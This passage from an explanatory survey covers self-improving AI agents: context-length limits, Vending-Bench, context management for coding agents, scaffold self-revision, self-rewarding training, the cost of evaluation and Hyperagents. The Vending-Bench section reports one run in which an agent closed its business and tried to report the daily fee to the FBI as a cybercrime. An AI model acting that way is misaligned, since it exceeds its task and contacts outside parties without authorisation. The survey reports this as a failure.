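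Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for simple retrieval. In Liu's test, a model has to find a river's secret code, which is given in one sentence among other text. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated text, a model with 1.5 billion weights was still at least 96% accurate. With other sentences about secret codes in the same places, its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Blocking the unrelated text, as Du and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy by 46 points, although leaving it visible did no harm. Liu suggests that blocking creates long gaps between positions that the model never saw in training.

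The explanation is in how a model divides its attention. If the right piece of text has a score of s* and the others have scores sⱼ, its share is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

If the right token scores 10 and unrelated tokens score 0, a thousand unrelated tokens reduce the right token's share of the attention only to 96%, but a single other token that also scores 10 reduces it to half. Thirty thousand unrelated tokens would reduce it to 42%, so a context of that length is harmless only if the scores are further apart.

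Liu's result is less surprising given that most of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. The prompt didn't indicate which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The models were also small. Adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, which supports Du and colleagues' view that length can harm reasoning.

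The river test still resembles a problem that self-improving agents have. After an agent edits a function ten times, its history may contain ten very similar versions, of which only the last is current.

### Vending-Bench

Long-running agents don't necessarily fail because their context window is full. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but could save information in a notepad, a table and a vector database. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens.

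Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model eventually stopped selling in at least some runs. The table compares when sales stopped with when the history first reached 30,000 tokens, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the history was full |
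|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input can't be the only reason for the failures. But nine averages are too few to rely on, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro would raise the correlation to 0.81. Even a correlation that high wouldn't prove that a full window stops sales, because a model that does less each day takes more days to fill its window and gets through more days before the run ends.

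The logs, which are better evidence, show that agents often assumed an order had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. They tried to stock the machine, got an error and strayed from the task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee was still coming out of its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The agent could have avoided this by checking the inventory again later, which doesn't require a longer memory.

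Memory tools didn't prevent such failures. Claude wrote long daily summaries in its notepad but never read them. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more history did worse. They did only five runs for each size, and the results varied widely, so this isn't strong evidence that more history is harmful.

### The same agent with a larger window

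Fan, Zhang and colleagues ran the same coding agent with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026). In one version, the run ended when the history overflowed the window. Other versions removed old tool output, summarised old steps or did both. The table shows how many of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved with Nemotron-3 550B, the largest of the four models tested.

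| Window | Run ends at overflow | Old tool output removed | Old steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 51.4% | 58.4% |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

An agent that could not shorten its history depended heavily on the size of the context window. Averaged over the four models, 78.7% of runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000. At the smallest size, a typical run ended after 20 to 30 steps, usually while the agent was still looking for the code it had to fix. Removing or summarising old text extended runs to between 50 and 180 steps, depending on the model and method, and agents got as far as testing their fixes.

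A larger window and simple context management both let an agent work usefully for longer, but they mostly solve the same problem. With summaries, the agent did as well with a 64,000-token window as with a 128,000-token one. The smallest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved only about 25% of the tasks even with the largest window and both context management methods.

One version let the agent retrieve tool output that the scaffold had removed. Models rarely used this option, and it made no clear difference to their scores. Perhaps little of the removed text was still useful, or the models failed to identify when they needed it. Running a command again is also often as easy as retrieving its earlier output.

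*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of managing the history largely disappeared with a window of 262,144 tokens, which fewer than 1% of tasks filled. On 169 tasks, the difference in partial-credit scores was −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +3.9. The tests of different window sizes took place at different times, so the comparison between them is less reliable.

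But fixed rules may not be the best way to shorten a history. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a coding agent to decide for itself when to summarise and what to keep. The agent improved both with a 16,000-token window and with a 256,000-token window that never overflowed. The second gain may have come partly from better coding, since the training rewarded the agent for solving tasks, but old material may also distract a model before its window is full.

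Longer tasks might need larger windows. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write a whole software project, all the top models had long windows, but GPT-5 did poorly despite having one. Models also differ in many other ways, so testing one model with different window sizes is more informative.

*EdgeBench* compared Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks that each lasted 12 hours. Both agents could keep files and notes outside the window. The agent with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours, but its lead had narrowed to 4.4 points after twelve.

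The agent benefited from its earlier work. On 17 tasks, a continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1 on average. Files can preserve much of that experience, which may be why a context window five times the size added only a few points.

### Which early agents ran out of room?

Auto-GPT was probably the most affected, because its history kept growing and GPT-4's context window was small. STOP was less affected, because its improver was a short program and its model calls didn't build up a long conversation.

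SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like all the other models in Vending-Bench, it accepts at least 100,000 tokens, enough for a 5,000-line program and a fairly long history. The Darwin Gödel Machine also wrote some context management for itself. But a scaffold that ignores the limit can still exceed a large window. SICA's later run on GPT-5 models got stuck on requests that were too long, which a simple rule for dropping old messages would probably have prevented.

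## Limits that remained: fixed weights, costly tests and too few new ideas

An agent's self-improvement loop may stall even with a capable model, a good editor and room for a long history. Rewriting the scaffold doesn't change what the base model knows. Testing each change costs far more than making it. After a while, the model's proposals tend to add less and less.

### How much can a scaffold add?

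Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 67%, but if the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it is only 0.5%. A scaffold that makes several attempts and picks a good one can therefore improve results a lot when the model sometimes finds the answer, but very little when it almost never does. A scaffold can also raise the chance of success on each attempt by supplying a tool or a missing fact.

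Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much extra attempts help on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. GPT-5.4 mini solved 57% of them on its first attempt. It solved 78% when it had up to five attempts and saw the benchmark's own test results after each one. The larger GPT-5.4 solved 76% on its first attempt. The smaller model still solved 78% when it could revise its scaffold between attempts, instead of only its answer.

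A better model also makes better proposals, as in STOP. The blog post *research loops* describes agents that run series of five-minute experiments. These agents proposed more effective changes after GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.3-Codex in the same scaffold.

Fixed weights leave more room for improvement on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trial and error. The score reflects how far the agent gets and how many actions it needs compared with people. The researchers started from an existing scaffold for these games and gave each agent 2,000 actions per game.

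| Model | Fixed scaffold | Agent can revise its memory | Agent can also revise its skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 to 100, which accounts for about 3.5 of its 17 points. An agent can make up for knowledge its model lacks by writing down the rules it discovers. But each agent revised its scaffold for one game at a time, and the score is its best result on that game. The experiment doesn't test whether the scaffold's tools would help with the next game.

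### Training the model on its own output

In principle, training removes the limit of fixed weights. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) describe an early training method, STaR, from 2022, in *Position*. The model attempts problems with known answers, and a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. If the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. Developers then train the model on the successful reasoning and repeat the process. STaR needs problems with known answers, so it is hard to apply to tasks where nobody knows the answers.

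Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the known answers with the model's own judgement. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt and scores them. A training method called direct preference optimization then uses pairs consisting of a preferred response and a rejected one. For each pair it minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × (a − b))

Here a is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred response's probability has changed since the start of the round, b is the same for the rejected response, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The constant β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula includes no check on whether the model's judgement is correct, so if the model prefers fluent wrong answers, training makes them more likely.

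After three rounds, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also got better at judging.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) later applied the method to the much smaller Llama 3 8B, with one more round of training than before. It compared the method with a version in which the model also judges its own judgements, so that training improves the judge too. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the advantage of longer answers.

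| Round | Self-rewarding | Gain | With judging of judgements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.92 | | 22.92 | |
| 1 | 26.93 | 4.01 | 27.85 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 30.38 | 3.45 | 32.66 | 4.81 |
| 3 | 34.87 | 4.49 | 35.45 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 35.49 | 0.62 | 39.44 | 3.99 |

Plain self-rewarding gained about 4 points per round at first, then almost nothing. The benchmark has only around 800 prompts, so chance can move a score by a point or two. But the version with a better judge led by 4 points, which suggests that the original judge had become the limit. An AI judge's preference is also a loose measure of ability, because a model can win more comparisons without gaining any new knowledge.

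*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that performance fell in the third round, both for its own method and for one that used the model as its own judge. With another Llama 3 8B model, the self-judging method went from 20.3% to 21.8% and then down to 16.9%. The paper suggests that using the same prompts in every round may have contributed. Fresh prompts may not be enough, though, since the four-round Llama 3 experiment drew a new sample of prompts for each round.

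Agents that can train a model themselves don't always benefit from it either. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment where agents can change both a scaffold and a model's weights, the more heavily trained candidate scored lower in eight of ten comparisons and gained a single task in each of the other two. If training made no difference, a result at least this unfavorable to it would occur about 5% of the time. Each score comes from one evaluation on a small set, so the scores are a poor measure of how much harm the training did. The most successful agents, which ran on Claude, spent more time diagnosing failures and limited harmful weight updates.

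### What it costs to recognise a small gain

A scaffold change needs no training, but it does need a test. The price of testing one version is

price = tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

SICA's published costs imply about $464 of testing per round. If each of its four benchmarks had 50 tasks, as SWE-bench did, that comes to 200 attempts at about $2.30 each.

One attempt per task is enough to notice that a change has broken the agent but far too little to detect a small improvement. Suppose a change raises an agent's true success rate on 50 tasks from 50% to 52%. If the old and new versions each go through all the tasks r times, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to

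√(2 × 0.25 / (50 × r)) = 10 / √r percentage points

The table shows what this means for the 2-point gain. The costs assume 2.30 dollars per attempt and cover both versions.

| Passes through the 50 tasks | Standard error in points | Chance that the better version scores higher | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 58% | $230 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 67% | $1,150 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 84% | $5,750 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 98% | $23,000 |
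| 196 | 0.7 | 99.7% | about $45,000 |

With one pass, the choice between the two versions is not much better than a coin toss. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Meeting that standard for a single 2-point change would take 196 passes and cost more than six times as much as SICA's entire run.

These figures are close to the worst case. Many tasks are so easy or so hard for an agent that it nearly always gets the same result, and such tasks add little noise. If the average variance within a task is 0.10 instead of 0.25, 78 passes are enough. With a cheaper model, at 10 cents per attempt, the 196 passes would cost 1,960 dollars, which a developer might pay once but probably not after every edit.

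Repeating the same 50 tasks also can't show how a change will affect performance on other tasks, because a change usually helps with some tasks and hurts with others. If its true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points (an illustrative figure), the average effect on a random set of 50 has a standard error of 2.8 points, which adding tasks would reduce but repeating them would not.

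Picking the highest-scoring version then makes it look better than it is. Suppose a loop tests 15 equally good versions once each on 50 tasks. The best score will on average be up to 12 percentage points above the versions' true level. A developer who looks only at the best score after each round will see steady progress even if there is none.

### Would extra attempts do just as well?

The money for testing new scaffolds could instead pay for more attempts at the tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench, starting from a scaffold with only a terminal. Each approach had five attempts per task. The table shows the average share of tasks solved by three models, first when the agent had to judge its own attempts and then when it had access to the benchmark's tests and needed only one success in five.

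| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| One scaffold revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Revising one scaffold for all tasks, the closest of these methods to SICA, did worse than trying each task five times. Without test results, it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, the best revised scaffold solved an average of 69.7% of the tasks per attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original, so most of the improvement to 79.0% came from having several attempts.

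Unlike extra attempts, a revised scaffold should also help with new tasks. The researchers tested this by using 45 tasks to revise the scaffold, 10 to choose the best version and the remaining 34 to measure it. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the revision. With two runs per model, this average could be off by up to 5 points, so the revised scaffold may have been slightly better or worse. But the result gives no sign of a gain like the one the agents had on tasks they were tuned on.

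Wang and colleagues think that a better scaffold may not help much on Terminal-Bench. A terminal and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the model. Their results on ARC-AGI-3 and on a set of long strategy and simulation games fit this explanation, because games give detailed feedback after every attempt and even strong models still have a lot to learn in them. In the strategy and simulation games, agents with a 12-hour limit that revised their scaffolds scored 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.8 with GPT-5.4, compared with 48.3 and 45.9 for agents that only revised their solutions.

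### One good change and then another?

In a 2026 Hacker News post, *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, the developer megadragon9 described spending a couple of weeks trying to get an agent to improve its own scaffold for terminal tasks. He concluded that an agent can propose a meaningful one-time change, but that continuous improvement is mostly a problem of running the experiments well. The system has to decide which changes can safely build on each other. One person's experience with one project is weak evidence on its own that agents get stuck after a single change.

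*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine to analyse how much each edit changed an agent's score. Comparing parent and child scores directly would be misleading, because an agent that scored high by luck tends to have children that look worse even if the edit did nothing. The paper therefore uses half of the tasks to judge the parent and the other half to measure the change.

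Agents with higher scores didn't make better edits. For each extra point in the parent agent's score, the effect of its edit fell by 0.15 points (95% interval −0.35 to +0.02). The average effect of an edit also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. If agents had been getting better at improving themselves, that effect should have grown or at least held steady.

Agents that edited themselves did get better at not breaking things. In the SWE-bench run, 43% of their attempts in the first half produced a working agent, and 55% did in the second half. When the starting agent made all the edits, the share fell from 42% to 23%. The starting agent had more trouble editing better agents. Across both benchmarks, the odds of a working result were about 60% lower when the agent being edited scored 10 points higher. The better agents had presumably accumulated more code, which fits Yin and colleagues'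 warning that a program becomes harder to edit as it grows.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's advantage over a version with a fixed editor seems to have come from fewer damaging edits, which kept q down in the expected-gain formula. There is no sign that self-editing raised p or g. Zhang and colleagues instead attributed the advantage to self-improvement that compounds.

Changes that help individually may also interfere with each other. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that specific changes to a scaffold usually work better than general reminders, but that combining them can alter their value. For example, a routine for checking answers and a rule for making a second attempt might each help an agent that has five minutes per task, but an agent using both may run out of time. A loop that tests each change separately before installing both would not detect this conflict.

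Some agents do build on earlier changes. In *VISTA* (2026), an agent revises the scaffold around a model that controls robots. On one task, the first round of revisions raised the success rate from zero to 56.3%, and a second round that kept the earlier changes raised it to 100%. On another, the success rate rose from 50% to 68.75%, and a later branch scored 100% and did so again on a retest. These percentages are consistent with 16 attempts per test. If so, a single perfect score could occur with a true success rate of about 80%. Even so, a rise from zero to 100% in two rounds is hard to explain by luck. Robot tasks may suit this approach because a failed grasp shows fairly clearly what needs fixing.

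### Planning and judging one's own learning

Liu and van der Schaar attribute stalls to the self-improvement loop itself. In most self-improving agents, a person decides in advance what the agent practises, how it learns and what counts as success. They call this extrinsic metacognition (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). They argue that lasting improvement requires intrinsic metacognition, where the agent takes over these decisions. It would have to assess its own strengths and weaknesses, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether its way of learning is working.

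They argue that a fixed loop can fail in two situations. The tasks may change, so that a method that suited school mathematics no longer works for, for example, motor skills. The agent may also outgrow the loop, because a model that improves faster at solving problems than at checking solutions will eventually produce answers that its fixed checking step can't evaluate.

Voyager, which chose its own tasks, is their example of an agent partway between the two designs. It outperformed a version that followed an expert-written curriculum. But it learned every skill by the same procedure and could not change that procedure if the procedure stopped working.

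FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't fit this argument well, since people designed their loops and the loops still kept finding improvements for a long time. Both had reliable scorers. Chen and colleagues see the evaluator as the bottleneck that recurs everywhere, and they find that self-improvement is strongest where the check is strongest. An agent with full control over its own learning would still need a way to tell whether a new learning method was better than the old one.

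Some evidence suggests that changing the procedure can restart a stalled search. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific problems that can revise how it organises its search. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle between them as large as possible, the agent's record stood for 35 attempts, until it changed how it allotted computing time. On a different mathematical problem, a record lasted 41 attempts, until the agent started to show its workers the code of the strongest other solutions. These may be partly coincidences, because the plateaus might have ended without the revisions.

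### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could edit itself, but a fixed procedure designed for coding determined what it worked on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. In the main experiments, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests stayed fixed.

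This freedom brought no advantage on coding. After 80 rounds, the median score over five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The researchers then ran the system for 100 rounds on two very different jobs at once. Agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and they had to write reward functions, the formulas used to score a robot's performance during training. They practised by writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that made a four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests for both jobs.

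| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents clearly outperformed the systems with a fixed meta agent or no archive. They also did slightly better than the version people had adapted to each job, but that difference could be due to chance. So they roughly matched, without help, what a person could do by rewriting the instructions.

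The agent improved less than the rise from 0 to 0.710 suggests. It scored zero at the start because its answers weren't in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early improvement came from learning to use the interface. For comparison, tossing a coin would get about half the decisions right, and a published reviewing agent scored 0.630.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned something general about improvement. They froze meta agents from the finished runs and used them to improve an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the median score rose from 0 to 0.630, while the original meta agent made no progress. When they transferred only the meta agent and started the task agent from scratch, the gain was still 0.620, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

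The transferred meta agents had given themselves some useful habits, such as keeping a record of scores across rounds and notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, an agent recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far and that it then accepted 94% of papers. In a later note, it described stricter rules for rejecting them.

This is better evidence of learning to improve than anything from the early attempts, but it shows a head start more than accelerating improvement. When the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with a transferred agent reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and runs that began from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the ability to improve were compounding strongly, the gap should have widened over those rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

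The system's gains were small when it started from a good design. It raised the accuracy of a published grading agent from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, but the average size of the agent's errors hardly changed.

Hyperagents can still stall. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) compared several systems on speeding up a piece of low-level code. Hyperagents and OpenEvolve, another program that evolves code, tended to plateau once their way of choosing and changing candidates stopped producing anything useful. The paper's own system, AEvo, can revise that process during a run. It kept improving, but its best result fell only from 1,138 processor cycles after 100 rounds to 1,121 after 200, a reduction of 1.5%.

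### AI systems in AI research

By 2026, companies were using language models for much of the work of building new ones, which is a larger version of the same loop. In an essay summarised by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also said that people still choose which research problems to work on. Chen and colleagues use the essay to frame their survey, not as evidence.

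Writing most of the code doesn't speed up the whole process by the same factor. If coding takes up a share c of the work and becomes x times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − c) + c / x)

If coding is 40% of the work and becomes five times faster, the whole process becomes about 1.5 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the process would only become 1.7 times faster, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Doubling the overall speed would require automating at least half of the work, including some of the planning, waiting for experiments and judging of results.

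A test in July 2026 looked at research without a ready-made score. Researchers who had submitted two papers to the NeurIPS conference agreed to let an agent work on their questions before the papers were public, so it couldn't look up the findings. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further credits for experiments. It managed the engineering by itself. The researchers then graded its papers as conference reviewers and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have spent months on a question may favour their own way of answering it. But the result fits a pattern in which agents carry out experiments well and have more trouble deciding which ones are worth doing.

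Agents do better when a program can score their research. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated loop that worked on nanochat, a small open-source project for training language models. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that carried over beyond the experiments. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early predecessor of GPT-4, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. About one experiment in 35 produced a useful change, and each change cut training time by about 0.6% on average. A loop can rely on such small gains only if it can run hundreds of tests. The company Prime Intellect later ran 10,000 trials of the same loop and beat the human baseline.
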